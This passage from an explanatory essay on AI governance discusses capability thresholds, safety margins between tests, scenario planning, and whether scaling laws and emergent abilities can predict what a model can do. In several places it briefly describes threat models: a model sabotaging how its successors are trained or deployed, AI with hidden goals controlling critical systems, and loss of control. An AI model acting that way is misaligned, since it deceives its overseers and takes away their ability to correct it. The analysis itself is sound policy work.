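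Suppose a model falls just short of the warning level at one test. By the next test its effective compute may have grown fourfold, so the developer may first detect the problem at four times the warning level. The danger lies at six times that level. This leaves room for the model to grow by another factor of 1.5 while staff run the tests. The general rule is

safety margin ≥ test interval × growth during testing

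The sixfold margin above covers a fourfold increase in effective compute between tests and a further 1.5-fold increase during testing (6 = 4 × 1.5). METR's 2025 draft suggests lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, so the same margin would leave room for a threefold increase during testing.

This arithmetic works only if the cheap test gives its warning at one-sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute. To know that, the developer must forecast how ability grows with scale. The forecast covers only the interval between two tests, so it is much shorter than those needed for a rule about 2029, but it can still be badly wrong if an ability appears abruptly. Anthropic dropped its fixed margin because it could not make this forecast with confidence. METR (2024) recommends measuring abilities on a continuous scale where possible, because developers can then state the margin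 in units of ability and forecast how quickly a model will use it up, which is much harder with a pass-or-fail test.

A model can also become more dangerous after its developer finishes training it. Better prompts, new tools or a little extra training may bring out abilities that the tests missed. A company that controls access can test again and withdraw the model if necessary. But it can't take back weights it has published, so the safety margin for an open release has to cover every improvement anyone might make later. Karnofsky leaves open whether a stricter rule for open models would be worth the loss of their benefits, but the need to forecast further ahead is a good reason to consider such a rule.

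Counting the interval between tests in effective compute helps because tests become more frequent when progress speeds up. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, a fourfold increase would take about seven months. If it grew a hundredfold, the same increase would take less than four. But the tests don't become quicker to run to match, especially those that require people to work in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk and reported in February 2026 that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Quick tests no longer helped much either, because Anthropic's models passed most of them.

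Safeguards raise the same problem over a longer period. If protecting the weights against a capable thief takes a year and the margin lasts seven months, a developer must either start before the warning or pause after it. A credible willingness to pause therefore reduces the need for forecasts, because a developer that won't pause has to predict the threshold early enough to finish the safeguards. Karnofsky expects companies to do some forecasting anyway, estimating when a dangerous capability will arrive and hiring accordingly. METR's draft includes a form for this, in which the developer gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its estimate for each danger. These estimates guide preparation, while the duty still depends on the test. Tying the duty to a test is better than putting a date in the rule, but it offers less protection if the developer won't pause, and GovAI reports that in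 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

### What a threshold can measure

Capability is one of four quantities that developers and regulators could use as a trigger. The table draws on the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

| Threshold | What it measures | When people can know it | How it fails |
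|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Misses small but dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
| Capability | What a model can do | During or after training, through tests | Ignores who has access and how well society can defend itself |
| Outcome | Whether a model would enable a specified harmful scenario | After testers have defined the scenario and tried the model against it | Realistic and complete scenarios are hard to write |
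| Risk | How likely a harm is and how severe it would be | Only as an estimate, with wide uncertainty | The estimates are unreliable, and companies have an incentive to keep them low |

The measures lower in the table are closer to what people ultimately care about but generally harder to obtain. Other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These industries have long records of accidents and component failures. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and they must also consider attackers who adapt to the safeguards.

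Koessler and colleagues still think risk thresholds are useful for setting capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first choose an acceptable level of risk. It would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests for it in the usual way.

This procedure corrects a weakness in lists of dangerous abilities. Companies have mostly asked whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, and less often how likely that is. A threshold set this way may be too strict if, for example, attackers can't get access to the model. Thresholds for biology and hacking may also represent very different amounts of risk, which could lead a company to spend heavily on the smaller one. Measuring both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal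 the mismatch. But the result is only as good as the estimates, and Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

Outcome thresholds are a compromise between risk and capability thresholds. Each specifies a harm, such as an attack by a small group with little training, and is crossed if the model would uniquely enable that harm. This allows for the fact that the same knowledge can serve medicine and weapons. But the word "uniquely" creates a loophole. Once one company has released a model that enables the attack, a second company can argue that its own equally dangerous model adds nothing new.

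### Compute as a filter, capability as the trigger

Koessler and colleagues would use compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny and capability to decide which ones need stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum also considers compute useful at most as an initial filter. Flagging a harmless model for scrutiny leads to some unnecessary tests, but requiring stronger safeguards for it may force the developer to build expensive protections or withhold a useful product. A rough measure is therefore acceptable for deciding which models to scrutinize, especially if it is available before training begins, but decisions about safeguards require evidence about the model itself.

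A filter can also miss a dangerous model, which then receives no tests. This becomes more likely as training methods improve. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could reach the same ability with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, far below a threshold set at 10^26. Better data and new model designs can have the same effect.

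Choosing where to draw the line involves a similar tradeoff. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three positions, using figures that were current when it appeared:

- Above the frontier, at 10^26 FLOP, the line would catch only models with new abilities that are difficult to predict.
- At the frontier, at 10^25 FLOP, the models it catches may already be dangerous.
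- Below the frontier, at 10^24 FLOP, it would be the most cautious choice but might impose needless burdens.

The third position makes the most sense for a filter, provided that the first duty is light. It is reasonable to require a cheap set of tests for many harmless models, but not to require that their weights be secured against foreign spies. Regulators could also include models that fall below the line if they are capable enough. METR's template for companies behind the frontier has such a general capability threshold. It would catch some small but strong models, though only if their developers ran the tests.

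### Dangers that are not on the list

Every if-then commitment requires someone to identify the triggering capability in advance. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six future capabilities that could deserve advance preparation. METR's 2025 draft always analyzes four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These lists reflect a good deal of expert work, but a model could pass every test based on them and still become dangerous in a way they omit. Karnofsky admits that risks nobody has thought of may matter more than those now receiving attention.

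Defenders can reply that lists are easy to revise. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues for releasing a framework early and iterating, as in software, rather than waiting until it is finished. Companies have shown that they can revise quickly. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and updated it several times in less than five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on July 8.

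The changes in version 3.0 show both the value and the risk of this flexibility, since a company can remove dangers from its list as quickly as it adds them. According to GovAI, Anthropic added a category for high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates how developers train or deploy its successors. It also separated new chemical and biological weapons from known ones. But it removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, which the earlier policy had kept under assessment. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI released its first model with High cybersecurity capability that same month, which shows that two well-informed companies can disagree about which dangers to list.

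A general clause can cover some of the gap between revisions. METR's draft requires the developer to look beyond the four standard dangers, at harms to public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also calls for open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore what a model does without looking for one particular ability, and for monitoring after release. The Frontier Model Forum gives four criteria for deciding whether a newly found danger deserves formal treatment:

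- The model adds substantially to the danger compared with existing tools.
- The harm could be severe and widespread.
- There is a credible path to it, even if it is unlikely.
- It could happen very quickly or be impossible to reverse.

A clause like this requires a developer to search and to act on what it finds. But the clause can't specify the test or the safeguard in advance, so it lacks much of the preparation that makes if-then commitments attractive. It also gives the developer more room to decide that a worrying result doesn't count. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations. The problem is likely to be worse when nobody has written down the threshold.

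Some safeguards are useful against many dangers, including unlisted ones, which is a strong argument for preparing them early. Karnofsky's main example is protecting the weights, which keeps thieves from getting the model and using it for any purpose. Protecting the weights doesn't help when the danger comes from the company's own use of the model, as with sabotage. In that case, the developer needs to restrict what the model can do on internal systems and monitor its behavior.

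The trigger could also be a harm that has already occurred. The newsletter Transformer describes a proposal by AI researchers for a blueprint that would match policy responses to possible conditions, including model capabilities and demonstrated harms. Triggers based on harm would suit problems that build up through many small incidents, which Karnofsky considers a poor fit for if-then commitments. Such triggers would be of little use against a pandemic, because the first clear evidence of harm could be the pandemic itself.

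A list may also put the right dangers in the wrong order. OpenAI's 2025 framework places helping novices make known biological threats at High, and helping experts develop highly dangerous new ones at Critical. A model trained mainly for scientific research might gain the second ability first, because designing a pathogen and coaching a beginner through laboratory work require different skills. A developer that waited for a model to reach High before building tests for Critical would not detect this. The solution is to test for each ability separately and apply the matching safeguard when a model gains it, regardless of order. The developer then doesn't need to predict the order, but it must have tests and safeguards ready for several stages at once, including some that its models may not reach for years.

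## The case for planning across many possible futures instead of stages

Even a developer that tests for each danger separately has to assume that the dangers will appear as abilities of a model. A third group of researchers thinks AI may develop along routes that no staged scheme describes. They want governments to choose measures that would help on many different routes rather than base policy on one.

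According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the government had anticipated nearly the right disaster. But its plans did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, which made the response to COVID-19 ineffective. An AI policy could fail in the same way if it identified the right danger but was wrong about a detail its safeguards depended on.

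Since the first staged schemes appeared, AI progress has come to depend more on training after the first phase and on letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) concludes that rules tied to a single input, such as the scale of training, are likely to be incomplete.

The upper stages may not form a sequence. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes AI that builds its own successors, AI that thinks like a human, AI that can do a wide range of economically valuable work, and superintelligence. Narayanan argues that none of these implies any of the others. A company could automate much of its own AI research and still be far from curing cancer, because the necessary clinical trials often take 10 to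 15 years. A classification scheme that treats these achievements as successive stages could get both their order and the gaps between them wrong.

### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission considered dust from unsealed roads to be the car's most serious problem, so even an ambitious early law might have focused on dust and done very little about crashes. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct and looking hard for signs that they need correcting.

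The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Collingridge was mainly concerned with technologies that become hard to change. In the evidence dilemma, rules become hard to change too, which matters for any scheme that writes its stages into law.

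Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues consider continued growth until about 2030 technically feasible. But they write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and whether better methods could forecast them.

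Even the average rate of progress is uncertain. One estimate is that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, with a plausible range of two to six times. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, in four years it would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at the low rate and 8 × 10^22 at the high one, a difference of about 80 times. A regulator who used the middle estimate to choose a compute threshold for 2030 could set it far too high or far too low.

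Bengio and colleagues therefore say that planning for several scenarios is essential. They present four paths to 2030 from the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), all of which they consider plausible.

| Path | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs a lot of help | Passenger aircraft speeds, which leveled off after 1960 |
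| Progress slows | A useful assistant that struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals by itself | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The first path, in which progress halts after 2025, is already out of date, because the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising through 2026. The other three remain possible and would call for very different policies, which is a good reason not to write rules for only one of them. But a set of scenarios needs regular revision too.

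### Resilience when experts disagree

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton, base a policy program on this uncertainty. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations and laws change slowly. Others expect a superintelligence that people might be unable to control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle the disagreement soon, and ask what governments should do in the meantime.

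Narayanan and Kapoor reject two obvious ways to choose policy when the future of AI is uncertain. The first is compromise, which they argue fails because some measures that help in one future do harm in another. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which they consider a greater danger if AI is a normal technology. The second is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its harm and choose the policy with the lowest total. Insurers can do this for car accidents because they have records of millions of similar accidents, and poker players can do it because they know which cards are in the deck. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophes have neither a comparable record nor known odds, so estimates of their probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

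They recommend policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Most of these aim at resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They come in four groups:

1. Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, through research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency requirements for developers.
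3. Preparing for AI risks directly, with early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defenses.
4. Spreading access and control, for example through open models, competition and a larger number of regulators.

The first three groups should help whatever happens. The fourth might make a superintelligence harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. Planning for many futures therefore still leaves some hard choices between them.

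Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust fixed categories. A law might class all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk, although they range from deciding claims to reading scanned forms. The risks can differ more within such a category than between categories. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) applies a similar argument to capability. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable and has immediate effects, but no comparable event marks the arrival of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Morris and colleagues that the danger depends partly on how much autonomy people give a system.

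In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make one concession to thresholds. They accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement and therefore want early warning of it. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan similarly defended their framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. This condition matters because several leading companies say they are trying to bring about such a discontinuity.

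The journalist Derek Thompson considers AI abnormal partly because an AI that improves itself could develop dangerous abilities very quickly. He also argued that the government may need extraordinary powers to keep dangerous products off the market. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions gain little time, because openly available models are at most months behind the best closed ones. They would use that time to protect the places an attack would hit. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would help against bioterrorists whether or not they used AI.

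Their example from cybersecurity is less reassuring. Automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no person could match, and they became a standard part of defense because defenders had them too. But Astra can also chain new flaws into working attacks, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. A few months' delay before such a model becomes widely available could be valuable to these organizations. A capability threshold could provide that delay, and how much it helped would depend on investment in resilience.

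In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization to study these questions, including the prospects for recursive self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central.

### How to plan without agreed probabilities

Planners speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or even on the list of outcomes. Methods for making decisions in this situation date mostly from the 2000s. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they have shaped US defense planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection. The usual approach is to predict what will happen and then prepare for it. These methods instead have four steps:

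1. Build a varied set of scenarios, choosing them for their differences and not for their likelihood.
2. Test each proposed measure in every scenario.
3. Keep the measures that work acceptably in most of them, and add cheap protection against the worst.
4. Name signposts, which are observable changes that would prompt a revision of the plan.

Suppose a ministry can afford either a detailed licensing system for today's riskiest uses of AI or a team to investigate any serious AI incident, but not both. The licensing system would work very well if progress slowed, but would keep officials busy with obsolete categories if progress accelerated. The scores here are invented, and higher is better.

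| Measure | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing system | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Incident team | 4 | 4 | 3 |

An official who gives the three paths probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% should prefer the licensing system, which has an expected score of 5.8 against 3.9 for the team. A colleague who gives them 30%, 40% and 30% should prefer the team, by 3.7 to 1.4. Neither can prove the other wrong, but a planner who looks for robustness can choose the team without settling the argument, because it is useful on every path. However, if progress slows down, the ministry will have given up six points by choosing the team.

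Governments often exclude unlikely futures before making this comparison. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. This keeps the list manageable, but it requires officials to estimate the probability of new risks, which are the hardest to estimate.

### Britain's five futures

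The UK already has a set of scenarios that avoids such estimates. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures and deliberately gives no likelihoods. The futures combine six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. The scenarios assume no new action by the UK government, so officials can test a policy in each one and see where it fails.

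| Capability in 2030 | Scenario | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has slowed | Slow Burn | Adoption is limited and defenses contain most harms |
| Progress has slowed | Open Frontier | Strong open models spread widely and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Progress has continued | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms |
| Progress has continued | Transformation Economy | AI displaces many workers and most of the profits go overseas |
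| Progress has taken off | Take-Off | Countries race, neglect safety and give AI with hidden goals control of critical systems |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios are the most useful pair for judging staged schemes. AI has the same capability score in both, the lowest of five. But security scores 4 out of 5 in Slow Burn and only 2 in Open Frontier, where the best open models are nearly as good as closed ones. A staged scheme based on capability would put both scenarios in the same stage, even though Open Frontier needs much stronger defenses.

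The scenarios have become outdated quickly. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which officials developed in 2023 and published only in April 2025, included futures called "AI Disappoints" and "AI 'Wild West'". The office had to rewrite the whole set for the 2026 edition. Even the slowest scenario in the new set may be too conservative. It has AI in 2030 supporting scientific discoveries but unable to drive breakthroughs by itself, yet AI was already doing so in mathematics within months of publication. Officials who treat this scenario as a safe minimum could therefore be unprepared for AI that already exists.

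Xavier proposes a simpler version for ministries, courts and other public bodies. Their rules should remain usable if AI progress slows, continues at about its current rate or speeds up substantially. An agency would classify each use of AI by the kind of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether officials could reverse a mistake. It would review its arrangements every three or six months. This is still a classification scheme, but an agency can apply it without knowing which capability will come next. Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

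### Rating what governments would need

A government cannot tell from scenarios what to buy or whom to hire. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot that tries to address this problem for AI crises. They chose four classes of danger: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they picked three choices with two options each and looked for a scenario to fit every combination.

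For biological dangers, scenarios differ by whether someone intends the harm, whether that person is authorized to use the AI in this way, and whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread. One scenario might involve a terrorist with a freely available model, and another an accident at an authorized laboratory with exclusive access. Three two-way choices give eight combinations, so four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the pilot's matrix covers 28.

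This procedure is meant to expose bias in the choice of scenarios. The United States once based its emergency planning on 15 national scenarios, 12 of them involving terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was weighted toward terrorism over other threats. Combining possibilities systematically doesn't eliminate such bias, because somebody still picks the dangers and the two-way choices, but it makes the bias easier for critics to see.

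The team then listed 65 things a government might need to do, each consisting of an action and a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For each scenario, a rater answers five questions:

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
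| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it improve the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would its use cause? | 1 to 3 |

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for harm. Under a stricter rule, only decisive capabilities pass, and these must score 3 for effectiveness. Other rules accept only capabilities with the lowest harm, or only those with no substitute. A capability's final score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

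Suppose that cutting off an AI system would end a crisis but interrupt important services, so a rater gives the shutoff 3 for effectiveness and 2 for harm. In that scenario, the shutoff passes the no-regret and decisive rules but fails the rule that requires minimal harm. Separate ratings let a government see this conflict, which a combined score would hide.

Coordination helps in many crises but rarely ends one, judging by the 13 of 65 capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues rated. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries led under every rule except the one for decisive measures. Mobilizing institutions passed that rule in only about one of 28 scenarios (4%), while cutting off deployed systems passed it in about nine (32%).

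Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking holds up, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because all but one require only moderate effectiveness, which broad activities such as mobilizing institutions will achieve almost by definition. The pilot makes a reasonable case for organizing a response early, but a government that bought only the top-ranked capabilities might be unable to stop anything, even if it coordinated well.

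In a crisis, a government could usually improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so lacking any one of those could cause the whole response to fail. Improvisation was more often possible in biological and cyber crises, where existing institutions could handle part of the response.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative. At most two members of the research team rated each capability, and many ratings are informed guesses about actions no state has taken. Another team would have drawn up different scenarios. Because the method gives every scenario equal weight, the choice of scenarios implicitly determines how likely each kind of future is assumed to be. The method also describes what a competent government would need without checking what any real government has.

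### Are signposts just thresholds?

The last of the four steps partly brings back what this approach was meant to avoid, because a signpost, like a threshold, is a condition that someone has to define, measure and act on. Xavier even calls for "if-then" triggers that would automatically tighten access or suspend a system when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, offers five tests that could serve as signposts. Makrehchi expects the typical effects of AI to be predictable but its most extreme risks to be much harder to govern. Each test looks for a change from one situation to the other:

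- Simple scaling models stop predicting how well AI systems perform.
- AI systems substantially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and incident reporting can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress.
- AI overwhelms labor markets, schools and the law within months, leaving no time to adapt.

These signposts cover much more than the abilities of one model, but none has a numerical cutoff. Officials would have to decide how large a forecasting error counts as a failure, or how little human oversight is too little. Dutch flood planners can measure the sea level and work out when a dike will no longer be high enough. Nothing in AI is as easy to measure, so a signpost can provoke the same disputes as a threshold.

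Defenders can answer that mistakes about a signpost do less damage than mistakes about an if-then trigger. Under an if-then commitment, the main safeguards may not take effect until a test shows that a model is dangerous, so a missed warning leaves people unprotected. Under a robust plan, the most widely useful measures are already in place, and the signpost only prompts officials to reconsider the rest. The signpost can therefore be less precise, and it can be a falling price or a series of accidents as well as a test score.

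This answer works for general preparations but not for drastic steps. A government that wants to shut down a company's AI system will need clear legal grounds, which a scheduled review of scenarios does not supply. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave the question of when to act out of their pilot. They present their method as a supplement to existing preparedness work, and a government that used it would still need thresholds for its most forceful powers.

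### Who pays, and who is responsible?

Preparing for many futures means paying for things that may never be needed. Mengesha and colleagues expect a broad set of scenarios to produce a list of capabilities that would cost far more than any realistic budget allows. A staged scheme can delay some of this spending until a danger is closer and make the developer pay for much of it.

In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs money and action from many more people than restrictions on AI companies do. Legislators must provide the funds, agencies must work together, and hospitals and small businesses must improve their own defenses. They admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well, and that it has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support. They reply that strict controls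 would cost more. Nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and inspections, even with the advantage of a scarce material to control. Many defenses would also be useful against dangers unrelated to AI.

The reply on cost is plausible, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. When a company's policy requires it to secure a model at a certain stage, outsiders can hold that company responsible if it fails to do so. If resilience depends on hundreds of agencies and thousands of businesses, each can assume that another will act. Reporting laws have a similar problem. California's transparency law requires developers to report serious incidents, but a report achieves little unless some agency can respond to it.

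Mengesha and colleagues propose two inexpensive remedies. Governments should name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, and they should check whether it has working relationships with the AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators whose help it would need. During the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had to build these relationships after the emergency had begun. The UK assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026 but has still not put a single body in charge of working out what an AI crisis would require of them.

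## Do training compute and training loss show how capable a model is?

Thresholds and signposts both depend on measurements, and tests of a finished model come late. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins and measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning starts. If either number reliably predicted the finished model's capabilities, governments could base duties on it and gain some extra warning.

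Training compute and training loss can show how capable a model is only if more compute lowers the loss and a lower loss brings new abilities. Researchers can predict how compute affects loss well as long as training methods stay the same, but it is much harder to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. Since 2024, a growing share of progress has also come from sources that are not reflected in one or both measures.

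### From compute to loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along smooth curves, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), a group at DeepMind, published the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

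L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- *L* is the loss per token.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word.
- *A/N^a* is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and *B/D^b* is the extra loss from using a limited amount of text.

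The group trained more than 400 models and estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Its own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.937

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla used about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With ten times as much compute, a developer could increase both the parameters and the tokens by a factor of about 3.2. The predicted loss would fall to 1.865. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower it to 1.814, a smaller improvement than the first.

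Even predicting training loss requires knowing more than total compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. It used about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, almost as much as Chinchilla, yet the formula predicts a higher loss for it, 1.993. The gap between the two models' predicted losses is more than three-quarters of the reduction Chinchilla would get from a tenfold increase in compute. Chinchilla also did better on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, scoring about 67.5% to Gopher's 60%.

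The constants are less certain than they look. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed much of DeepMind's data and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their corrected version predicts that ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by about 0.053, compared with 0.072 in the original. An error of this size would matter if a law set a threshold at a particular loss, but it doesn't undermine the basic finding that loss falls predictably as compute grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

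These forecasts work only while the training recipe stays the same. A different model design, a better selection of text or another way of splitting it into tokens changes the curve that relates loss to compute. A company that knows its recipe can therefore forecast its next model's loss, but a regulator who knows only the FLOP total cannot.

### From loss to abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that loss improved smoothly with scale, while particular abilities could appear abruptly. On three-digit addition, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters reached 8%, and the one with 175 billion reached 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the largest one to do so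 well.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. One of their examples is judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Models did no better than chance on this test until Google's PaLM, which was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

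Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If a model gets each of a task's *k* independent steps right with probability *p*, it gets the whole task right with probability p^k. A steady improvement in *p* can therefore look like a jump when the test gives credit only for a perfect answer.

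| Accuracy on each step | All of 10 steps right | All of 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | Less than 0.01% |
| 80% | 11% | Less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would more likely than not fail all of a hundred 50-step tasks. At 99%, it would complete about 60. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, its improvement was much smoother.

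The two sides were partly measuring different things. A terrorist who needs 50 correct steps to make a weapon gets nothing from 45 of them, so the jump in the last column is real for anyone the weapon could harm. But a developer that tests each step separately could predict the jump if it knows which steps matter. It can't rely on the formula alone, because a model that checks its own work may recover from mistakes and do better than p^k, while a single misunderstanding may ruin many steps at once.

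Later work tried to forecast task scores directly. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used compute to predict how much probability a model would give to the correct answers on a science exam, then used that probability to predict its score. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They used the results to predict whether ordinary models would gain the ability with up to four times as much compute. Anthropic's first safety policy set the same fourfold interval between tests, so this method could help a developer anticipate the next test's results, but it would be of little use for predicting the abilities of a model two years away.

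The successes don't generalize well. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment's setup could completely change the trend. One difficulty is that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on how it divides probability among the wrong answers, which its loss on ordinary text doesn't show. These studies also mostly cover short questions and models that haven't yet had reinforcement learning. Current risk thresholds concern abilities such as breaking into a well-defended network, which involve long tasks and models with much more training.

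### Getting more from the same compute

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Bengio and colleagues use a more recent estimate of a threefold gain each year, which is a similar rate.

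At a yearly gain of *g*, better methods overtake a tenfold difference in compute after

t = ln 10 / ln g

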